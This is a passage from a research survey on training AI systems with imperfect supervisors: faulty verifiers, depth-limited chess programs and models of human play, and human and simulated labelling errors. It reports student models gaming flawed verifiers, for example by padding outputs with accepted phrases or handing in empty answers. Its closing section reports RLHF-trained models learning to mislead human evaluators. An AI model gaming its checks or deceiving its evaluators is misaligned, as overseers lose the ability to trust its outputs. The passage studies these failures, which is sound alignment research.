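| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
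| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that went with good answers spread and led to a plateau. The effect of phrases that went with bad answers depended on how common they were. "Reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the student ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared, so the student did nearly as well as with a perfect verifier. The same fault can therefore be harmless for one student and disastrous for another. A different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it.

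Making the fault unreliable also helped. When "python" triggered a false acceptance only 80% of the time, the students were badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they did not exploit it at all. At that rate, a student that can get more than half the sums right earns more reward by solving them than by exploiting the fault.

An experimenter could apply the same measure to a truncated search that grades chess moves. A one-move search that counts pieces would reward the habit of capturing. Before training, the experimenter could sample the student's moves, score them against ground truth and calculate the conditional advantage of captures. A plateau would be more likely if captures were usually good in the chosen positions, and a collapse would be more likely if the positions had many poisoned pawns, which are bad to capture.

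### Fewer errors but worse training

A verifier with a lower error rate before training can still be worse to learn from. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts near misses and halved its range, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. The new verifier made fewer errors on any given set of answers, but the students trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

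The likely reason is where the range is centred. If the true answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a student that makes small mistakes is safest aiming for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105. The one-sided range therefore rewards consistent overestimates, while the wider range only fails to reward precision. The earlier experiments with equally accurate labels showed that where the errors fall matters when a student imitates its supervisor, and here a more accurate supervisor did more harm.

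Some faults are too hard for a student to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the fault only delayed training. The effect was worse when the range was around 300 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), probably because the students' answers were naturally close to that length.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all the experiments used one simple task, and most used a single hand-written fault. Real verifiers may have several faults that interact, and their errors may depend on the question as well as the answer.

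### Adding occasional ground-truth checks

Training for longer doesn't fix a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional access to a perfect verifier could help. Using it on one step in ten mostly turned plateaus into delays. The collapse still happened at that rate, only slightly more slowly, and preventing it took an accurate check on every second step.

In most cases the student kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the student learned nothing from the steps with faulty checks and improved only through the steps with accurate ones. This explains why a few accurate checks can be enough when the habit is harmless, such as opening with "Certainly". When the habit is harmful, the steps with faulty checks undo what the student learns from the accurate ones.

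Outside an experiment, there may be no perfect verifier. A slower, more careful check could take its place, but only if it doesn't miss the same errors as the faster verifier.

### How general are these results?

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies supports the broad pattern. They conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the student can find and reproduce it. Several of the studies used verifiers with natural faults rather than planted ones:

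- A language-model judge tended to accept generic opening phrases. After training against it, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".
- In another experiment with a language-model judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the student began to hand in empty answers.
- A program for logic puzzles checked only the predicted labels. Students listed the labels instead of working out the rule, and their true performance stalled from about step 250.
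- Software tests with gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

The software tests show that a systematic false positive isn't always exploitable, because a student may pass a weak test by accident without being able to tell why it passed.

The survey also found that programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one but reject about 7 to 14% of the right ones, while language models acting as judges are more likely to accept wrong answers. Plesner and colleagues saw the harm this can do when they replaced the test program with a language model that guessed whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's score peaked at 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and later fell, even as the judge's rewards kept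 rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the right results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each figure comes from a single run.

The evidence is narrow despite the number of studies. Of the 46 that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most concerned mathematics. Gupta and Joshi applied Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors to experiments that were not designed to test it. They also found no equivalent of the J equation for errors that a student can exploit, so nobody can yet calculate whether a particular fault will cause a plateau or a collapse.

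They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the student's own answers at the start and end of training, and reporting the true reward alongside the verifier's. This requires expensive checking for most verifiers, but with a programmatic verifier the experimenter can do it at every training step.

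## Do weakened game programs make the mistakes that people make?

Suppose a person and a program each choose a move in the same 100 chess positions, and each gets 80 right. They play equally well, but if their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about four positions, and they may choose different wrong moves in those. Matching how well people play is therefore much easier than matching which moves they choose. An experimenter can match people's playing strength by adjusting the search depth until the program wins about half its games against players of a given rating. But a supervisor that stands in for a human overseer has to match people's moves as well, because a student can copy only the mistakes in its labels.

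### Matching human moves at different depths

Chess websites have long weakened their programs by limiting search depth, so that ordinary players have a chance of winning. Lichess offers eight computer opponents, each with its own depth limit. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether limiting depth makes a program play more like a person or only worse.

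The researchers took games between Lichess players of similar rating and sorted them by rating into nine groups of 10,000 games, from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is about 1525). They dropped the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per group. For each position, they checked whether a program chose the move the person had played.

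The researchers compared three families of chess programs. The first was Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15. The second was Leela, which learns by playing against itself. They weakened it by using versions from earlier in its training. They built the third, Maia, by training networks like Leela's to predict human moves instead of winning ones. Each Maia network learned from 12 million games by players in one rating group. For each version, the table gives the share of human moves it matched in the rating group where it matched the most.

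| Program | Version | Human moves matched | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| | Depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| | Depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| | Depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela | Early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| | Late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia | Trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| | Trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
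| | Trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of people's moves, depending on its search depth and the players' rating group. At every depth, it matched higher-rated players better. If limiting the depth made Stockfish play like a weak human, the depth-1 version should have matched 1100-rated players better than 1900-rated ones. For almost every group, including weak ones, one of the deepest versions predicted the moves best, although it plays far better than those players do. Depths 11, 13 and 15 matched people almost equally well despite large differences in strength. Reducing the depth therefore made the program weaker without making its choices more like those of weaker people.

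The dip at depth 5 is surprising, and the researchers do not explain it. The difference between odd and even depths can't be the cause, since 1 and 5 are both odd. One possible explanation is that a one-move search mostly applies Stockfish's scoring rule, which human experts wrote, while a five-move search finds short combinations that look good only because the search stops there. Whatever the cause, an experimenter can't assume that searching deeper always makes a program more like people, or always less like them.

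Search depth also seems to affect a program's moves more than skill affects a person's. Stockfish at depth 9 and at depth 15 chose the same move 63% of the time. The Maia networks trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players agreed 65% of the time, despite the 800-point gap between those players.

Maia was the only family of programs in which a version could be aimed at a particular skill level, so that it matched the moves of players at that level more often than those of stronger or weaker players. It chose its moves without search. When the researchers added a search of just ten simulations, it matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often, and more simulations made no further difference.

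These figures count every move, good or bad, and good moves are easier to predict. In many positions, for example, everyone plays the obvious recapture. A program could therefore match 41% of moves while sharing hardly any of the players' mistakes. The researchers broke their results down by the quality of the human move only for Maia and Leela, and found that Maia predicted even large mistakes better than Leela did in almost every case. It is unclear how many human mistakes a depth-limited Stockfish would reproduce.

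They trained a separate network to predict when a person was about to blunder, meaning lose at least 10 percentage points of winning probability in one move. It learned from 182 million blunders and clearly outperformed simpler methods. Human blunders are therefore at least partly predictable, so a student could in principle learn to reproduce them.

Maia could replace a truncated search as the weak supervisor, but it always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. This removes many individual blunders, as it did in the chess models trained on weak players. An experimenter who wants the mistakes should sample from Maia's probabilities instead. Even then, the errors come from a trained network, so nobody can list them in advance or adjust one kind at a time.

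### A search that overlooks things

Psychologists mostly think that people choose moves by searching, though the result for Stockfish might suggest they don't. According to Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, tree search has become the main framework for modelling how people plan. The search in these models is very different from Stockfish's.

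Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model of a human player scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty. It chooses a move as follows:

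1. It occasionally plays at random.
2. Otherwise, it randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board, as if the player had not noticed them. They stay hidden for the whole of that decision.
3. It extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, adds random noise to the score of each new position, and discards any move that scores well below the best one.
4. After each extension it stops with a fixed probability, then plays the move with the highest value.

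The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters separately to each of 40 people, and the model then predicted 40.8% of the moves not used for fitting. This percentage isn't comparable with Stockfish's best figure in chess, which is close to it, because the two games offer different choices. Within the study, the model predicted people's moves better than a program that always made a correct move and broke ties at random. Among 22 alternative versions, only those with a score based on patterns, a search, and some way of overlooking patterns fitted well. When 30 observers watched clips of games and guessed whether the players were people or copies of the model, they were right only 55.4% of the time.

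Overlooking patterns explains a kind of mistake that no depth limit can produce. People sometimes miss a move that completes four in a row, or fail to block an opponent who is about to complete it. A search that tries every move finds its own immediate win even at depth 1, and the opponent's immediate win at depth 2. In the earlier example of 1,000 positions, the truncated search made all of its errors on the deepest positions, whereas people also make errors on shallow ones. Eye-tracking supports this account, since in most of the examples shown, the player never looked at the square that would have won or saved the game.

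People also search selectively. In an experiment in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, people looked for winning moves in similar games and could try moves on a practice board. They concentrated on winning lines that their own last move had opened up, and so tended to miss the opponent's winning moves. This habit still outperformed other strategies in these endgames, so at least some human blind spots come from a sensible way of saving effort.

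Planning depth still matters in this kind of model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five sessions, and their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, while the quality of the players' scoring rules slightly declined. The 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game also came to plan more deeply and overlook less, and their scoring improved too. With a limit of 20 seconds per move instead of 5, people planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

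The model estimates that people plan 4 to 6 moves ahead, which is more than players report. This is probably an overestimate, because the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A more sensible stopping rule gave lower estimates, but stronger players still planned further ahead. The trend also held in a version that searched every line to the same fixed depth.

In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on this study, Gobet and Waters (2023) note that researchers have argued for decades over whether experts search more or recognise more. The two explanations are hard to separate because the experienced players were better at reconstructing the game's important patterns in a memory test, and faster recognition would leave them more time to look ahead.

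### Inferring a budget from behaviour

A common way to model imperfect decisions is to add noise to the true value of each action, using the same formula as the scripted teachers that compared clips of robots. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that this model ignores how hard an action's value is to work out. For example, someone in a maze who prefers exit A to exit B may take A when the route is plain, but settle for B when A is just as close but its route is harder to find. The formula predicts the same choice in both cases because the values of the exits have not changed.

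Their alternative assumes that the person runs a search and stops it early. The observer has to infer the stopping point, or budget, from the person's choices. This would normally mean rerunning the search for every possible budget, but many searches produce a usable answer after each step, so one long run gives the choice that would have been made at every smaller budget.

They first tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, in a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. An agent considered the positions it could reach within its budget and estimated their value from the rewards and distances of the exits, ignoring the walls beyond. It favoured the direction that led to the best position. An agent with a small budget might therefore walk into a dead end because an attractive exit lay just behind the wall.

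The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly from their routes alone. It predicted 44% of their moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the noise formula and 16% for a search that assumed a budget of 20 for everyone. The noise formula could not distinguish agents with small budgets from those with large ones. However, the agents chose exactly as the method assumed, so the test shows only that the method can recover a budget from agents that actually have one.

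The advantage was much smaller with real people. In chess, the researchers trained one network to predict both the next human move and the game's result, then ran a Monte Carlo search with it.

| Model of human chess players | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 42.06% |
| Search with 100 simulations for everyone | 43.64% |
| Search with budgets inferred for each rating group | 44.17% |

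Adding any search accounts for three-quarters of the improvement, and adjusting the budget to the player adds only half a percentage point. The inferred budgets make sense, since they were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games.

This seems to contradict the finding that search made Maia worse, because both networks had learned from human games. The results may differ because Jacob and colleagues keep the final choice close to the network's original prediction, so the search adjusts a human-like guess instead of replacing it. Before search was added, their network also predicted fewer moves correctly than Maia did, although on different games, so it may have had more room to improve.

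### People who have never played before

The best evidence that a shallow search can model people comes from beginners. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 games by varying the rules of noughts and crosses. They changed the board size, the number of pieces in a row needed to win, or the number of moves in a turn, and in some games the first player to complete a line lost. In one of their experiments, 302 people played 40 of these games and noughts and crosses itself, and no one played the same game twice.

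The researchers compared the players' 9,892 moves with three models. The first looks one move ahead and scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line and how far it blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The second searches about five moves deep with a more sophisticated scoring rule. The third moves completely at random.

The one-move model fitted best in 37 of the 41 games. On average, it assigned the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and about twice the probability under random play. It did less well in noughts and crosses, where the players were not really beginners, and in some games where completing a line loses. Its advantage was also smaller late in the game, when there are fewer moves to consider and looking ahead is easier.

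The deeper model differs from the one-move model in both depth and scoring rule, so depth alone does not explain its poor fit to the moves. Another experiment shows more clearly which parts of the models matter. In it, 238 people estimated who would win each game before anyone had played it. The researchers had the models play games against themselves and measured how much of the variation in people's estimates the results explained.

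| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| One move ahead, with random choice | 81% |
| About five moves ahead, with a more sophisticated scoring rule | 65% |
| One move ahead, always choosing the best-scoring move | 53% |
| Random play | 47% |

Removing the randomness from the one-move model worsened the fit more than switching to the deeper model did. A standard truncated search always chooses its best-scoring move, so even at the right depth it would probably be a poor model of these beginners.

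### Adding search to a predictor of human moves

Another way to combine search with human judgment is to have a strong program score moves suggested by a network trained on human games. Carlson (2026) does this in *Matilda* with Maia-3, a newer member of the Maia family. Stockfish scores the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely, which almost always include the one the person played. A small network then learns how much to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on these scores. The adjustments are all zero before training, so any improvement comes from what the small network has learned.

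For blitz games by players rated above 3000, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. To check whether the extra training data explained the gain, Carlson trained matching versions with and without Stockfish's scores, and the scores accounted for most of it. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave similar results, except above 3000, where Leela helped less.

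Below 2800 the improvement was at most 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't show that ordinary players calculate too little for search to help predict them, because Carlson did not supply Stockfish's scores for blitz games below 2800 or for any games below 2500. For most of these players, there were therefore no search results to learn from. An experiment with the same method in Go is a better test, because it compares versions with and without search at each level. Search reduced the prediction error by about 2% for professionals and made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The reduction for professionals appeared in games from 2014–15 as well as 2025, so it probably does not come from players memorising computer moves.

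Carlson's search is much stronger than the people it helps to predict. It improves the prediction by identifying mistakes that those people avoid, which is the opposite of what a weak supervisor needs. Carlson contrasts it with Allie, which searches using only networks trained on human games and searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. A program like Allie is closer to a human-like weak supervisor because the judgments inside its search are also human-like.

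### Is truncation itself the problem?

The successful models of human play also stop searching early. They differ from a weakened Stockfish in almost everything else.

| | Depth-limited Stockfish | Model fitted to four-in-a-row players | Model of first-time players |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far it looks | The same depth every time | Varies from move to move | One move |
| Moves it considers | Nearly all | Those that score close to the best | All |
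| Scoring rule | Detailed and reliable | A few patterns, some of them overlooked | General progress towards winning or blocking |
| Final choice | The best-scoring move | The best-scoring move after noise | Random, favouring better moves |

The evidence therefore counts against truncation as a complete model of human weakness, but truncation could still be part of one. Stockfish at depth 1 evaluates positions with expert knowledge and never overlooks a piece, but it doesn't consider the opponent's reply. A weak human player, by contrast, judges positions more crudely and misses things on the board, but may still follow one promising line for several moves.

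No study has settled the question by changing a depth-limited chess program one part at a time and measuring, after each change, how many human mistakes it reproduces. Such an experiment would first replace the scoring rule with one learned from human games, then make the program overlook some pieces, then add randomness. The four-in-a-row study comes closest, because its researchers removed parts of their model one by one. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* compares this type of model with a neural network trained on human moves to find what the model is missing, then tests new mechanisms that the comparison suggests.

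An experimenter could already use the four-in-a-row model as a weak supervisor. Van Opheusden and colleagues have created 30 computer opponents with it, ranging from slightly weaker than their worst human player to slightly stronger than their best. They started from parameters fitted to people and produced stronger versions by doubling the size of the search, halving the noise or halving how often the model overlooked patterns. The model can also provide the correct answers, because with the noise and pruning switched off, 200,000 search steps are enough to work out the result of almost any position under perfect play. An experimenter could therefore compare two supervisors of equal strength, one weakened by searching less deeply and the other by overlooking more patterns.

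Random omissions and a depth limit might affect a student very differently. The model draws a new set of overlooked patterns for every decision, so it may miss a winning move once and find it the next time. A student that sees many similar positions could average these mistakes out, as it can with a noisy oracle. A truncated search repeats its mistake every time, so a student may find human-like lapses easier to overcome than a depth limit. But a person who has never learned that a certain pattern matters will keep making the resulting mistakes, and random omissions do not capture that.

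Using a small language model as the supervisor would not make the mistakes human-like either. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play the same four-in-a-row game and reconstructed the moves they considered from their written reasoning. The models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead on average. Even when they wrote out longer lines, a rule that scored only the position directly after their own move best explained their choices, whereas a rule with a full search better explains people's choices. When three of the models chose again with the deeper analysis deleted from their written reasoning, their choice hardly ever changed.

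The comparison with people is rough because the researchers read the language models' searches from text, whereas the human searches are inferred from moves. They could also analyse only models whose full reasoning is visible, such as DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may plan differently. But if a student does judge positions this way, it might copy a one-move supervisor's habits especially easily.

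Nearly all of this evidence comes from board games without hidden information or chance. The main exception is a game analysed by Jacob and colleagues, in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better example of purple. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener will interpret a word. Jacob and colleagues inferred that the least successful speakers used words literally and that better ones sometimes thought about the listener. But inferring budgets barely improved predictions when games were grouped by the players' skill (84.0%, against 83.9% for the noise formula), and made them worse when games were grouped by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

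Even within board games, van Opheusden and colleagues expect expertise in chess or Go to depend more on specialised knowledge, which their simple patterns leave out. People who review code or scientific arguments rely on such knowledge far more than on looking moves ahead, and none of these studies includes a counterpart to search depth for that work.

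## Do simulated labelling errors resemble those of human annotators and evaluators?

Human overseers mostly judge work, so their mistakes in judging matter more here than their mistakes in board games. Some of the most detailed data on judging mistakes come from image labelling, where researchers already know the correct labels.

### People's mistakes on small images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to relabel two standard image datasets. One of these, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object or animal, such as a truck or a deer. Three workers labelled each image, at a base rate of $0.03 per ten images, to produce a dataset called CIFAR-10N. The researchers rejected workers who answered in fixed patterns but did not screen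 anyone against the true labels, so ordinary mistakes stayed in the data.

A single worker was wrong on 17% to 18% of the images, and a majority vote of the three was wrong on 9.0%. In CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. Some of these "errors" are debatable. For example, when a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

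The CIFAR-10N figures imply that workers tended to mislabel the same images. If their errors had been unrelated, at least two of the three would have been wrong on 8.3% of images, so the majority vote could not have been wrong more often than that. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they all chose the same wrong label on about 240 images. Unrelated errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would produce about three such images. A few of the 240 may be mistakes in the official labels. The overlap is moderate, since voting still removed about half of the errors.

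Workers also confused some pairs of classes, such as trucks and cars, much more than others. A noisy oracle can reproduce this if the experimenter gives it a table of how often people mistake each class for each other class. But if people call 10% of trucks cars, the oracle will mislabel a random 10% of trucks, while people probably mislabel the ones that look most like cars.

To test for this difference, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar-looking images. The pattern of mistakes in the oracle's labels was nearly the same in all five groups, but in the human labels it varied between groups by far more than chance would explain. People's errors therefore depend on the image as well as on its true class, which makes them systematic by Gupta and Joshi's definition.

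The researchers then trained the same image classifier on human labels and on an oracle's labels with the same class confusions. The figures are the percentages of test images it classified correctly after standard training.

| Labels | Share wrong | Trained on human labels | Trained on oracle's labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
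| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17.2% | 85.0 | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5 | 56.7 | 76.7 |

On CIFAR-10, human errors lowered the classifier's accuracy far more than the oracle's errors did. With the majority-vote labels, human errors lowered it by about 5 points, while equally frequent errors from the oracle lowered it by less than 1. The classifier also memorised the wrong human labels more readily. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images, where a wrong label is easier to fit.

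The difference nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100. It also depended on the training method. Divide-Mix, which tries to identify wrong labels and then learns from those images without relying on the labels, did almost equally well with both kinds of error. Another method, ELR, did slightly better with human errors on CIFAR-10. Using random flips in place of human errors may therefore give roughly the right answer for one training method and a badly optimistic one for another.

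### Simulating both the item and the rater

A more realistic simulation would make errors depend on the item and on who labels it. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, express this as a probability

p(y | x, y*, r)

where y is the label given, x is the item, y* is its true label and r describes the rater. Simple random flips depend only on y*. To include the other two, the researchers used neural networks as raters:

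1. They split a correctly labelled dataset in two.
2. They trained a varied pool of networks on one half, changing the design of the network and the length of training.
3. These networks labelled the other half, mistakes included.
4. The researchers recorded facts about each network, such as its accuracy and training time, as a stand-in for a human rater's experience or skill.

To check the simulation, they used CIFAR10-H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 test images. For each image, they measured how far the simulated labels were from the human ones. For example, if 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", while 90% of the simulated raters say "cat" and 10% say "dog", the distance is 0.2. The table gives the average distance over all images, so lower is better.

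| Simulated error rate | Random flips | Flips that follow class confusions | Networks as raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

The networks' errors were the closest to people's at every error rate, but only by a small margin. Compared with random flips, the networks reduced the distance by 13% at the lowest error rate and 6% at the highest. Gu and colleagues do not give the distance between two groups of people, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains. The human data is also partly artificial, because people got only about 4.8% of the labels wrong and the researchers duplicated those wrong labels until the error rates matched.

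Simulated errors that resembled human labels more closely were not consistently harder to learn from. At the same error rate, the networks' errors tended to do more harm than random flips with two classes, but less harm with more than two. Human errors on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, did more harm than flips in most of Wei and colleagues' comparisons. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the flips and training methods differed, but they suggest that simulated errors can look more human without affecting a student as human errors do.

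Noise did less damage when Gu and colleagues started from a pretrained model. The CIFAR results may therefore overstate the harm that human errors would do to a pretrained language model.

An experimenter could build a similar pool from programs, such as ten searches with different depths and scoring rules.

### Random flips that reproduced a human effect

The image studies suggest that random flips imitate people poorly, but in one well-known case they reproduced something that a more careful imitation missed. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the people who compare a chatbot's responses with cheaper simulated annotators. Like B-Pref's scripted teachers, these annotators choose the better of two outputs, but no formula supplies the true reward. They are 13 combinations of language model and prompt. Five use GPT-4, and eight use one of two older OpenAI models.

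A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, close to the 66% that people reached with each other, but it was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for the GPT-4 prompt and 26% for the pool of 13. It rose to 43% when the researchers reversed a random 25% of the pool's choices to imitate people who contradict themselves.

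The flips mattered when the researchers trained a reward model on the preferences and then a chatbot on the rewards that model predicted, as in the robot experiments. With human preferences, the chatbot's responses improved for a while and then got worse, even as the predicted reward kept rising. This over-optimisation also happened with the noisy simulated annotators, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt.

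A further test showed that the flips were mainly responsible. A single GPT-4 prompt with flips produced over-optimisation, while the pool of 13 without flips did not. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect. The match with human data at this rate therefore results from their choice, and is weak evidence that people's choices contain 25% random errors.

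The result has a fairly simple explanation that doesn't require human errors to be random. Angluin and Laird's formula implies that 10,000 comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. A reward model trained on less information makes more mistakes, which a chatbot can exploit. If this is right, cutting the number of clean comparisons to a quarter should also cause over-optimisation. That would be an easy test of whether the flips imitate human errors or only make the reward model worse.

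The experiment also could not detect every kind of human error, because the same kind of annotators supplied the training labels and judged the finished chatbot. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so at similar rates (64% and 63%). If all annotators overrate long answers, a chatbot that writes longer ones will score higher. After training on human preferences, the average response grew from 278 characters to as many as 683, and the researchers still saw invented facts. A shared bias like this could do a lot of damage without showing up as over-optimisation.

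AlpacaFarm seems useful for comparing training methods. The ranking of 11 models in simulation almost matched the ranking with human feedback (a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for the models the researchers trained themselves). AlpacaFarm was less useful as a source of training labels. People preferred the responses of a model trained on the noisy simulated preferences to those of a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 44% before that training. Training on preferences from the consistent GPT-4 prompt raised this to 50%, and training on human preferences raised it to 55%.

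A later study, *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024), did not find the same harm from flipped labels. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reversing 25% of the human preferences changed the chatbot's score on a ten-point test from 6.72 to 6.73, and reversing 75% lowered it only to 6.58. But the chatbot had scored 6.75 before this training, so it probably learned little from the preferences. The study is therefore weak evidence against the AlpacaFarm result, though it suggests that the effect of flips depends on the training method.

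### Errors that vary with the person and the moment

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a human labelling error into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + situational noise

A truncated search has only the first part. A pool of different programs adds the second, and random flips at a fixed rate add a crude version of the third.

Even a few annotators can differ in which labels they favour. In a dataset described in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One chose "neutral" most often, while another was the most inclined to see a contradiction.

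Situational noise is harder to simulate, because people's reliability changes as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks individual CIFAR-10H annotators through their sessions. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed in distinctive ways, so the examples show that such drift happens but can't establish how common it is.

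Fatigue can also change the pattern of answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, with a clear trend for two of the three. Agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This fits the idea that tired annotators repeat their last answer, though the sample is very small. A student model could learn this habit only if it had access to the order of the items, so in most training sets these errors would look random.

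Other inconsistencies do not average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the same person rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset about harmful requests, 16.7% of paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

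In that dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. If their inconsistency were only random noise around the same opinions, the two halves would have had similar averages. But part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. There is no ground truth for how harmful a request is, so the study cannot show which annotators were more accurate.

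*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that errors caused by an annotator's changing state carry over into the reward model and the finished chatbot. An experimenter could test this by training one student on labels from a program whose search depth falls, or whose error rate rises, after every hundred labels. A second student would train on labels with the same number of errors spread evenly over the session.

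### Errors that the output causes

A student can also change how often people err by changing what it shows them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks where they could check the model's work against known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

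They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preference data. For coding, they had too little human data to train a reward model. The people they watched checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

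The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, they judged outputs for the same 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. The false positive rates below cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

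| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Coding, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

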